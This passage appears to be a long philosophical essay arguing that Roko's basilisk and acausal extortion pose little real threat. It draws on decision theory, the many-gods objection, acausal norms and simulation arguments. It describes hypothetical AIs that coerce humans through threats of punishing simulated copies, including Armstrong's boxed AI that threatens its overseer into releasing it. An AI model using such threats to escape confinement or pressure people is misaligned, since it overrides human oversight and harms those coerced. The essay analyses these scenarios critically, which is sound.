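Human weakness can even take the place of a commitment, so a person doesn't need strong willpower or a decision to refuse. The threat works only on people who follow the argument to its end, so it can't move someone who loses track of the argument, distrusts long chains of reasoning or never acts on them.

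The difficulty of making binding commitments also protects people from making bad ones. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, the feature of UDT that makes an agent stick to a policy chosen in advance, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then".

His experience also shows that someone can understand a decision theory without acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who badly wants to get fit but hates each visit to the gym. If she follows CDT, she skips today's visit because going today won't make her go next week. If she follows FDT, she goes because she will face the same decision next week and can expect to make the same choice. Many people can follow this reasoning and still skip the gym.

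Reading about logical decision theories therefore doesn't make someone an agent who sticks to a policy of refusing acausal threats, or one who gives in to them. Someone could explain every step of Alice's reasoning without being disposed to leave Bob the money.

### Not thinking about it

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat has no force if its target can't receive it. The target of ordinary blackmail can therefore refuse to open letters or answer the telephone, but this works only if the blackmailer knows that the message won't arrive. If a baron blackmailing a countess wrongly believed that she had read his letter, he might expose her for ignoring it.

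An acausal threat reaches its target only through the target's own reasoning, so someone who stops reasoning about it in effect never receives it. Yudkowsky's 2010 advice not to think in detail about blackmailers follows this logic. The AI might try to prevent this by also punishing people who avoided thinking about it. Armies similarly punish sentries for falling asleep, even though a sleeping sentry can't hear an order, but sentries learn that rule while awake. The AI can't announce a rule to anyone, so people would have to predict this second threat too, in as much detail as the first, and those who stopped thinking early would not have done so.

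An ideal agent would not need deliberate ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares show why with a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the first. An agent following evidential decision theory would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. She would therefore pay for a blindfold beforehand. An agent following functional decision theory would not need one, because she would leave the $1,000 even when she could see the million.

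Someone who would refuse to give in to a threat loses nothing by fully understanding it, so not thinking about the threat protects only people who might otherwise give in. Since few people can be certain how they would respond, not thinking about it is a sensible precaution against a danger that probably doesn't exist, and it takes no special knowledge.

### Whether it can be too late to stop

Some people fear that they have already thought about the AI too deeply to withdraw. They believe the AI would know that they had once modelled it, and that they can't undo that by stopping now.

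Suppose Alice reads Bob's program and works out that he will punish a refusal, but forgets all of this before deciding what to do with her money. Bob's program can no longer influence her decision, so if he can foresee that she will forget, he has no reason to threaten her. But if she forgot the program and still remembered concluding that she should leave the money, the program would influence her decision through that conclusion, and Bob could still have a reason to threaten her. Past reasoning therefore gives a blackmailer a motive only if it affects what the person later does.

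A defender could object that a UDT agent chooses its policy without using what it later learns about how things turned out. Such an AI might still take into account a period when the thinker could have given in, even if they later lost interest. But it would gain from threatening them only if, during that period, the thinker's prediction of its behavior had depended on its policy.

One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had thought about the subject for about ten months and worried that they had done so in too much detail. They describe imagining an AI, an alien or a human and considering some of its characteristics "in a kind of general way". Imagining an AI this way produces only a guess about it, so the person has not created a threat and can stop at any time.

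### What LessWrong's moderators advise

A LessWrong moderator writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that a new user worried about Roko's basilisk or something similar turns up about once a month. Other users often used to explain why there was no need to worry, and the new user would reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered. The moderator's impression is that no amount of explanation satisfies people in this state. Worrying about the problem feeds their anxiety, and looking for a complete answer keeps them worrying.

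The moderator also argues that if thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, people should stop, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out the possibility that more thought would reveal a useful precaution. But the only precautions anyone has proposed are refusing and no longer thinking about it, and neither requires further analysis.

The post recommends ordinary measures, which are getting enough sleep and exercise, eating well, spending time with friends and finding something else interesting to think about. Someone who finds exercise difficult could start with a ten-minute walk. It may help to ask a friend for one or two conversations of a set length, preferably in person or by video, to understand the subject well enough to move on. The post also recommends therapy, and suggests seeing a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent,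 in case depression or an anxiety disorder is involved. A commenter adds that a therapist can treat this anxiety without understanding acausal trade.

The moderator calls these suggestions first guesses and has not seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, so there is no evidence about which works best. The moderator does report knowing roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, are not worried about extortion, and mostly get on with their daily lives.

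## Which of many possible AIs the thinker has imagined

A thinker can obey a threat only if they know what it demands. In the familiar story, the demand is to help create the AI. But many superintelligences are possible, and one of them might punish people for helping another. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* credits this objection to Interstice, a LessWrong user. Interstice suggested that so many AIs could compete for influence over their potential creators that no human could make a well-informed decision to obey any one of them. The others would also have a reason to commit to punishing anyone who did.

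The AIs in two published versions of the story want conflicting things. Roko's AI was benevolent and wanted money to go toward reducing existential risks. Horosphere drops the assumption of benevolence and imagines an AI that wants to exist because it can't pursue its goals otherwise. Money spent on making superintelligence safe would make Roko's AI more likely, but it might prevent Horosphere's from existing.

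### The comparison with Pascal

The objection resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that it is rational to bet on God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible benefits of believing are so vast. The many-gods objection is that other gods might reward different beliefs. Diderot noted this long ago, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager*.

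To apply the objection to the basilisk, let *p* be the chance that an AI will exist that punishes people for not helping it, and *q* the chance that an AI will exist that punishes people for having helped the first one. If both punishments have the same badness, *H*, helping the first AI removes an expected harm of *pH* and adds one of *qH*. Helping is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than what the thinker gives up by helping. A 1% chance of the first AI gives the thinker no reason to help if there is also a 1% chance of the second.

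Philosophers disagree about how strong the objection to Pascal is. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* disputes the common view that it is decisive, at least in its most ambitious form, though the paper's subtitle is "A Defeat, Then a Resurrection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes an "ecumenical" reply to the objection, that if several gods offer infinite rewards, it might still be rational to believe in some god or other. The notes answer that a machine could also supply infinite pleasure, whatever people believed. They add that there could be a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, which Michael Martin called a "perverse master".

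A perverse master, one that punishes people for helping it, is easy to imagine among gods, who need no reason for what they do. It is much less plausible among AIs, because an AI that wanted to exist would be discouraging the help it wanted. But a rival AI would have the same kind of reason to punish people for helping its competitor as the basilisk has to punish people for doing nothing. The objection to the basilisk can therefore rely on rival AIs without assuming perverse ones.

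The basilisk also differs from Pascal's wager in a way that favors its defenders. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value in the usual arithmetic, so betting on a god a thousand times less likely than Pascal's has the same expected value. If the AI's punishment is very bad but finite, the less likely threat counts for less. A defender can therefore answer the objection by showing that *p* is larger than *q*, which would not help Pascal.

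Pascal's mugging is a variant of the wager without infinities. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous but finite reward in return, or threatens an enormous harm if he refuses. However improbable Pascal finds this, the stranger can name a figure large enough to make up for it. The mugger is standing there and says what he wants, and even if he is lying about his powers, he clearly wants the wallet. The thinker has no such evidence about what an AI would want from them. But only the mugger's word supports his claim to magic powers, whereas people might really build a superintelligence. Horosphere stresses this difference, arguing that the AI could arise on the thinker's own planet within a few decades, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider than a mugger's story does.

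### Why the possibilities might not cancel out

The best reply to the many-AIs objection is that the possible AIs are not equally likely. In *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong thread, one participant points out that future AIs will not be picked at random from all possible minds. People will build them to do something useful, such as making paperclips, and most possible minds could not do anything useful. Many-gods arguments therefore "don't work automatically", though the participant allows that their conclusion may still be true.

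A defender can add that almost any AI with goals would prefer to have been created, because it can't achieve them otherwise. Predicting this doesn't require a detailed model of the AI. Someone who can't guess a chess program's next move can still expect it to give up a pawn sooner than a queen. The thread's original poster considers a version of the ecumenical reply, in which donating to AI research in general would help all the possible AIs at once.

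The familiar story also stands out because more people have considered it than any other. People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing the option that stands out most, as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. If AIs and humans had to settle on one demand without communicating, the one in the familiar story would be a natural choice.

These points break the exact symmetry. There is no reason to think *p* and *q* are equal, and a threat against people who did nothing is simpler than a threat against people who obeyed some other threat. But the thinker can't infer from an AI's preference for existing which acts would have helped it to exist. Suppose two projects are racing to build the first superintelligence and the leader is a day ahead. A donation speeds up research everywhere but helps the second project slightly more, so the second project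 wins. The leader's AI would have preferred the thinker to keep the money. If only one AI can end up in control, anything that makes one candidate more likely makes others less likely, and the thinker can rarely tell which ones an act will help.

The conflict would be milder if the rivals were very similar. An AI might not mind much if a slightly different version of itself existed instead, and people who worked on the general design would have helped both. But if the thinker's choice only affects which of two nearly identical AIs exists, neither has much to gain by influencing it. A threat is worth making only if the choice matters to the AI, for example by affecting whether humans build a superintelligence at all. A single person might have very little influence on that, and it could go in either direction, since someone who speeds up AI research might also alarm people into stopping it.

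The story's fame is even weaker evidence. It affects what people expect from an AI, but which AI comes to exist will depend on what engineers build. At most, fame could make this threat more useful than others, because more people would already know about it. But they would know about it whatever the AI's real policy was, so an AI that wanted to use their fear could bluff.

Horosphere replies more generally that logical decision theories were partly a response to coordination problems, so it would be strange if superintelligences that used them could compete acausally but not cooperate. They might benefit more by agreeing on a single demand, which would replace many conflicting threats with one. For example, AIs with very different goals could all prefer that humans build some superintelligence rather than none, and each could agree to punish people who had not helped build one.

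The possible AIs could in principle make such an agreement, but it would be hard to keep. Only the AI that came to exist would have to carry out the punishment, and by then it would already have what it wanted. Some of the possible AIs would also care about humans and oppose the agreement. The agreement could influence the thinker only if the thinker knew that the AIs had made it and on what terms, and knowing this is harder than predicting one AI. A thinker who was only guessing that the AIs had agreed would guess the same if they had not, so the agreement would gain its members nothing.

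The asymmetry reply therefore refutes the claim that every threat has an equal and opposite one. At best, it gives the thinker a faint reason to think that one act is safer than another. If the punishment were bad enough, even a faint reason could seem to outweigh any ordinary sacrifice, and similar reasoning leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. But that conclusion takes the chance of punishment for granted, and that chance depends on whether any of these AIs would have a motive to punish.

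### Whether conflicting demands leave the danger in place

The many-AIs objection makes some worried readers more afraid. They reason that if one AI would punish them for helping and another for not helping, they will be punished whatever they do. They would then have no reason to comply with either AI but would still be in danger.

Part of this worry comes from adding up threats that can't all come true. If a single AI ends up controlling the future, the thinker faces at most that AI's policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this AI will punish people, divided equally among ten kinds of AI with incompatible demands. A thinker who obeyed one of them would still face a 9% chance of punishment, and one who obeyed none would face 10%. Imagining another hundred kinds of AI would divide the same 10% into smaller parts without increasing it. If every possible AI exists in some branch of the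 universe, as some of these readers believe, the same reasoning applies to the share of branches in which each AI exists.

The 10% in this example was an assumption, and conflicting demands are a reason to lower it. If the thinker notices the conflict, sees no reason to comply with any of the demands, and ignores them all, the compliance difference is zero for every AI, so none of them has a reason to punish the thinker.

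This is less certain for a thinker who doesn't ignore the demands. Imagine one who can tell perfectly which of *n* rival AIs are making real threats, and who picks one of these at random to obey. Let *G* now be what an AI gains if the thinker helps it instead of a rival, and *K* again its loss from punishing them. If all the others are making real threats, a real threat gives an AI a 1/*n* chance of being picked, and a bluff gives it none. Following through then pays only if

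*G*/*n* > (1 − 1/*n*)*K*, which simplifies to *G* > (*n* − 1)*K*.

The gain has to exceed the loss if there are two rival AIs, and be 999 times as large as the loss if there are a thousand. An AI that stood to gain many galaxies might still find the threat worthwhile, so the number of rivals alone doesn't make this thinker safe. But the thinker is in danger only because they can tell real threats from bluffs, and a human who can't do that gives none of the thousand AIs a reason to follow through.

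Imagining AIs that would punish people regardless gives the thinker more to worry about, but none of those AIs would have got its motive from the thinker's reasoning.

### Norms among many agents

The possible AIs might also constrain one another. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that people who think about acausal trade focus too much on deals with a single partner. An agent that can reason about one distant mind can reason about many. It would do better to work out what many of them value, using argument rather than simulation, since all of them might then reward it.

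They could also reason about rules. Critch describes an acausal society in which each civilization has some influence over what the others tolerate and can refuse to trade with those that behave badly. Common practices become obvious points of agreement, and this agreement makes them more common.

The norms Critch considers most likely concern boundaries such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch does not list a norm against extortion, but he comes close when he suggests that civilizations with no causal contact should get our consent before invading our surroundings with copies of themselves. An AI that used threats to make humans build it would break that rule.

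A norm of this kind would matter most to an AI that could gain from a real threat. If other agents refused to deal with extortionists, the AI would have to consider the trade it would lose by punishing people. The norm might also appeal to agents that could otherwise threaten each other, because each would give up extortion in return for no longer having to fear it.

Critch offers all this as reassurance, but he doesn't claim that it makes anyone safe. Humans often break norms they accept, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover or obey acausal norms. A reviewer of his post adds that Critch has produced little convincing mathematics for the role of boundaries, and that the norms could depend on facts about the universe that nobody on Earth knows. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals, and humans would be breaking the norm against them without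 realizing it.

### Whether the norms would cover humans

Even if superintelligences agreed not to extort one another, they might not extend the agreement to humans. The usual reason to treat others well is that they will then treat you well, and the reviewer notes that this gives little motive to an agent with nothing to fear from them. Humans might not be advanced enough to count, or they might count as agents that have already broken the rules by how they treat animals. Horosphere also compares humans to animals, which people leave out of their bargaining because animals can't argue their case. Minds that reason fluently about acausal agreements might leave out humans for the same reason.

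*Worrying less about acausal extortion* accepts that humans probably can't take part in such a society yet. It compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have laws and relationships among themselves. The child depends on the adults' rules about children, and nobody knows what those rules are.

One possible reply is that a norm protecting everyone is simpler than one with an exception for weak minds, so more agents would arrive at it. Horosphere answers that simplicity can't be the only thing that matters, or every mind would spend its time on Boolean algebra. Another reply is that if the AI excluded everyone below some level of ability, a more capable mind might exclude it in turn, so it would have a reason to support a norm that protected the weak. Horosphere thinks this might work, but adds that an AI could also have good reason to believe that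 nothing more capable would ever threaten it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* suggests a different test for membership, in which the norms cover everyone who honestly tries to work out and follow them, and anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement is excluded. Humans could pass this test despite being weak, though their treatment of animals might count against them. An AI that extorted humans would fail it, but exclusion would deter the AI only if it valued what the other members could offer.

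A stronger reply is that the weakness that might exclude humans from the norms also makes them poor targets. Horosphere would exclude them because they can't reason fluently about acausal agreements. But an acausal threat works only on someone who can reason well enough to know whether the AI would carry it out. If humans can't do that, the norms may not protect them, but an AI would gain nothing by threatening them.

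A defender could object that responding to a threat takes less understanding than joining an agreement. Scolding can keep a dog off the sofa even though the dog can't agree to a rule about sofas. But the dog has learned from earlier scoldings, and it stops responding if they stop. The thinker has had no contact with the AI and can only predict what it would do. To be open to its threats and still outside the norms, humans would have to be good enough at prediction to tell when a superintelligence is bluffing, yet too limited for other superintelligences to take into account. Minds like that could exist, but humans don't appear to be able to detect such a bluff.

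## Whether the thinker might already be inside a simulation

So far, most of the case against the AI's threat has relied on how little a human can know about the AI. The evidence claim avoids this problem because, if it is true, thinking about the AI is itself a sign that the thinker may be a copy the AI is already running.

### A threat from inside a box

Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010) imagines an AI confined to a computer, where it can only exchange text with a human who has the power to release it. As the human is about to walk away, the AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of him unless he lets it out. It would put each copy in the situation he was in five minutes earlier and mistreat those that refuse to release it. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. In Vice's retelling, *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince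 You That You're a Simulation*, the AI has already made a trillion copies and also promises to reward those that open the box.

Doubt about whether one is simulated can change even what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that Newcomb's predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating people's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that a mind depends on how its parts work, not what they are made of, such a simulation would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. If they are the simulated one, their choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so CDT recommends taking only that box instead of both, as it usually does.

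Neal had made the same point in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, where he also considers a friend who urges you to take both boxes. The advice is no longer persuasive, because the friend may not be there if you are in the simulation.

This doubt depends on how the predictor works. Neal describes predictors that are only fairly accurate and rely on statistical patterns without simulating anyone, and he thinks people facing them should take both boxes. An AI could likewise learn how humans respond to threats without running a conscious copy of anyone, so its predicting people would not by itself be a reason to think you are inside one of its simulations.

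### What the message supplies

Armstrong's human knows that the AI exists, and the AI tells him about the copies and what they must do. Someone who has only thought about the basilisk has learned none of this. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga describes a case where the evidence for a duplicate also comes from a message. Dr. Evil is about to attack the Earth from a moon base when the Philosophy Defense Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, with experiences indistinguishable from his, in a replica of the base, and that it will mistreat the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends false messages. Elga argues that, given this message, he should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil.

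To support the even split, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. When Al wakes up, his credence (degree of belief) in heads should be 10%. Learning that he was Al wouldn't change this, since the researchers make the duplicate either way. The disputed step is that his credence should also stay at 10% if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga defends this step with a variant in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knows that one of those two possibilities is true, but has learned nothing about how the coin landed. Together, these claims imply credences of 5% each for being Al and being the duplicate if the coin landed heads, and 45% each if it landed tails.

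Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical situations. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) adds that the laws of probability don't by themselves imply the principle, so it needs further assumptions about what is plausible.

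Even if the principle is right, it doesn't support the basilisk, because Elga applies it only to people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to give equal credence to every situation that would feel the same, since you would then have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as not. *Against Self-Location* (2024) similarly distinguishes "pure" self-locating uncertainty, where all the people you might be are in one world, from a superficial kind, where they are in different worlds. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure because he is certain that the duplicate exists, whereas the thinker must first decide how likely it is that there are any copies.

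### Counting the people who have the thought

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* presents an argument that someone thinking about the basilisk might already be in a simulation. It considers a person who asks whether they should do everything they can to bring about the simulation of someone asking this same question, who will suffer for answering no. The paper then compares two hypotheses. In the ordinary world, the only observers are the roughly 7 billion people on Earth, and perhaps 1 in 10,000 of them asks the question. In the simulated world, agents who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated people asking it, so nearly every observer does.

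The chance that a given observer has the thought is therefore 0.0001 in the ordinary world and about 1 in the simulated world. By Bayes' rule, having the thought multiplies the odds of the simulated world by 1/0.0001, or 10,000. The result depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds before taking the thought into account. If these were one in a billion, the new odds are

10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. The simulated world becomes as likely as the ordinary one only if its prior odds were already 1 in 10,000.

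The thinker also has evidence besides the thought itself. Most people who have worried about the basilisk remember weeks in which they mainly thought about other things. In an ordinary world, nearly everyone who asks the question has such memories, but simulators interested only in the question might leave them out. If only 1 in 10,000 simulated people remembered an ordinary week, having such a memory would cancel the whole factor of 10,000. A defender can reply that faithful copies would have all the original's memories, but then the AI would need enough information about the original to reproduce them.

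### Where the prior could come from

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-billion prior. Someone who started at 1 in 10¹⁵ would end at 1 in 10¹¹, and no observation shows which starting point is better. Estimating the prior requires judging whether simulated people can be conscious, whether anyone will have enough computing power to fill a universe with them, and whether anyone with that power would use it for this purpose.

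The last condition matters most, because the same calculation works for any thought. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is wondering whether to repaint the kitchen. If you are wondering that too, your thought favors a world full of simulated people wondering about their kitchens over the ordinary one by 10,000 to 1. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* acknowledges that the argument favors any world in which most observers share your present thoughts, and that it may lead to solipsism, the view that only your own mind exists.

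Rare thoughts produce large factors, but there are many rare thoughts. If simulators were equally likely to fill a universe with any one of a million thoughts, each would get a millionth of the prior chance that they fill it with a single thought. That more than offsets the factor of 10,000. The author replies that there is a reason why people in the simulated world would be asking this question, while a world of kitchen painters has no such reason. The prior can therefore be no better supported than that reason.

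### Two ways of sampling observers

The calculation relies on the self-sampling assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. Under this assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all conscious beings. Under its main rival, the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, so your existence counts as evidence for worlds with more observers.

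The two assumptions give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Under self-sampling, if the reference class contains only her wakings in the experiment, the answer is one half, because she was certain to wake either way. Under self-indication, it is one third, because there are twice as many wakings if the coin landed tails.

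For the thinker, the choice of assumption matters far more. In the ordinary world, 700,000 people ask the question. Suppose the simulated world contains 700 trillion people asking it, and that its prior odds are again one in a billion:

| Assumption | Factor favoring the simulated world | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all observers | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Self-sampling among people who ask the question | 1 | 1 in a billion |
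| Self-indication | 1 billion | Even |

In the middle row, everyone in the reference class has the thought in both worlds, so having it is no evidence for either. The self-sampling assumption doesn't specify the reference class. The factor is also 1 if exactly one observer in each world is "me, personally", a view that *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises as a possible flaw in the argument.

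Self-indication supports the simulated world much more strongly, and adding simulated people increases that support without limit. With a thousand times as many simulated people, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in that world's favor. But a world in which someone runs a thousand times as many copies as that, and treats them all well, gets a thousand times more support. Self-indication could therefore make the thinker confident of being a copy without giving them any reason to think the basilisk was running that copy.

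Philosophers have not settled how to reason in such cases. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) calls the general problem of updating beliefs about one's own location very difficult and still under debate. In *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, Bostrom finds paradoxical results in each of the three models he explores. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) whether you should expect to wake up as a simulation run by Newcomb's predictor. He thinks the question looks empirical, but that nobody can answer it without taking a position on matters many people would place outside science.

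### Whether a copy would have a reason to comply

If the thinker is a copy, the AI already exists, and a donation inside the simulation can't help to create it. Complying would benefit the thinker only if the AI treated copies according to what they decided. Dr. Evil knows that surrender will protect him because the message tells him so. The thinker has no such message, and a simulator might punish copies for refusing, punish them for complying, or ignore their decision.

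The observer-counting argument doesn't help the thinker choose between these possibilities, so the thinker still has to compare the demands of rival AIs. Each possibility describes a world full of people having the thought, so the thought favors each by the same factor of 10,000. If an AI that punishes refusal seemed twice as likely beforehand as one that punishes compliance, it still does afterwards.

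A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* also objects to asking whether one should do "everything" to satisfy the simulator. The commenter thinks a rational agent would ask how much to take away from its other goals, and that the answer is very plausibly nothing. If the thinker is not a copy, whatever they give up is a real loss.

In a harsher version of the boxed-AI story, the AI creates copies only if the original refuses, and mistreats them all whatever they decide. A CDT agent who cares only about its own treatment then has no reason to comply, because a copy can't protect itself by complying. An EDT agent may still open the box. If its choice is good evidence of what the original chose, refusing suggests that the original refused, that millions of copies exist, and that the agent is probably one of them, while opening the box suggests that there are no copies. But this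 reasoning works only because the AI has announced when it makes copies. Without an announcement, the thinker doesn't know which choice would be evidence that they are a copy who will be mistreated.

### Why anyone would run the copies

The boxed AI talks to the person it wants to influence, but he can't see inside the box, so it could be bluffing about the copies.

The AI in Roko's story has even less reason to run copies, because the original thinker lived before the AI existed and can't detect whether it runs a trillion copies or none. The copies could bring in a donation only if the original's choice depended on whether the AI really ran them, which is premise 2 again. The thinker can fear being a copy without having an accurate model of the AI, but the AI can't gain anything by running copies unless the original had such a model.

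An AI might simulate people for reasons other than punishment, such as studying history. That could make it more likely that the thinker is a copy, but an AI studying history would have no obvious reason to punish people for refusing to donate, and would probably simulate many who had never heard of the basilisk.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* proposes fear as a different motive. An agent might run and punish copies because it suspects that it is itself a simulation and that its simulator will punish it otherwise. A commenter answers that such an agent would be busy placating its simulator, which probably wouldn't involve spending time on "long-dead agents with no remaining causal power". The commenter allows one exception, a chain of simulators in which each punishes the one below for failing to punish others. But if each simulation uses only part of the computing power of the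 level above, the chain must have a top. The agent at the top has no simulator to fear, so it would start the chain only by mistake.

Fear of being simulated could also restrain an AI. Another commenter credits Rolf Nelson with the idea that people could commit to simulating AIs and punishing any that mistreated simulated people. The author replies that this might work as a deterrent, but would still mean harming simulated minds. An AI worried about being simulated would have the same problem as the thinker, since it wouldn't know whether its simulator wanted it to punish people or leave them alone.
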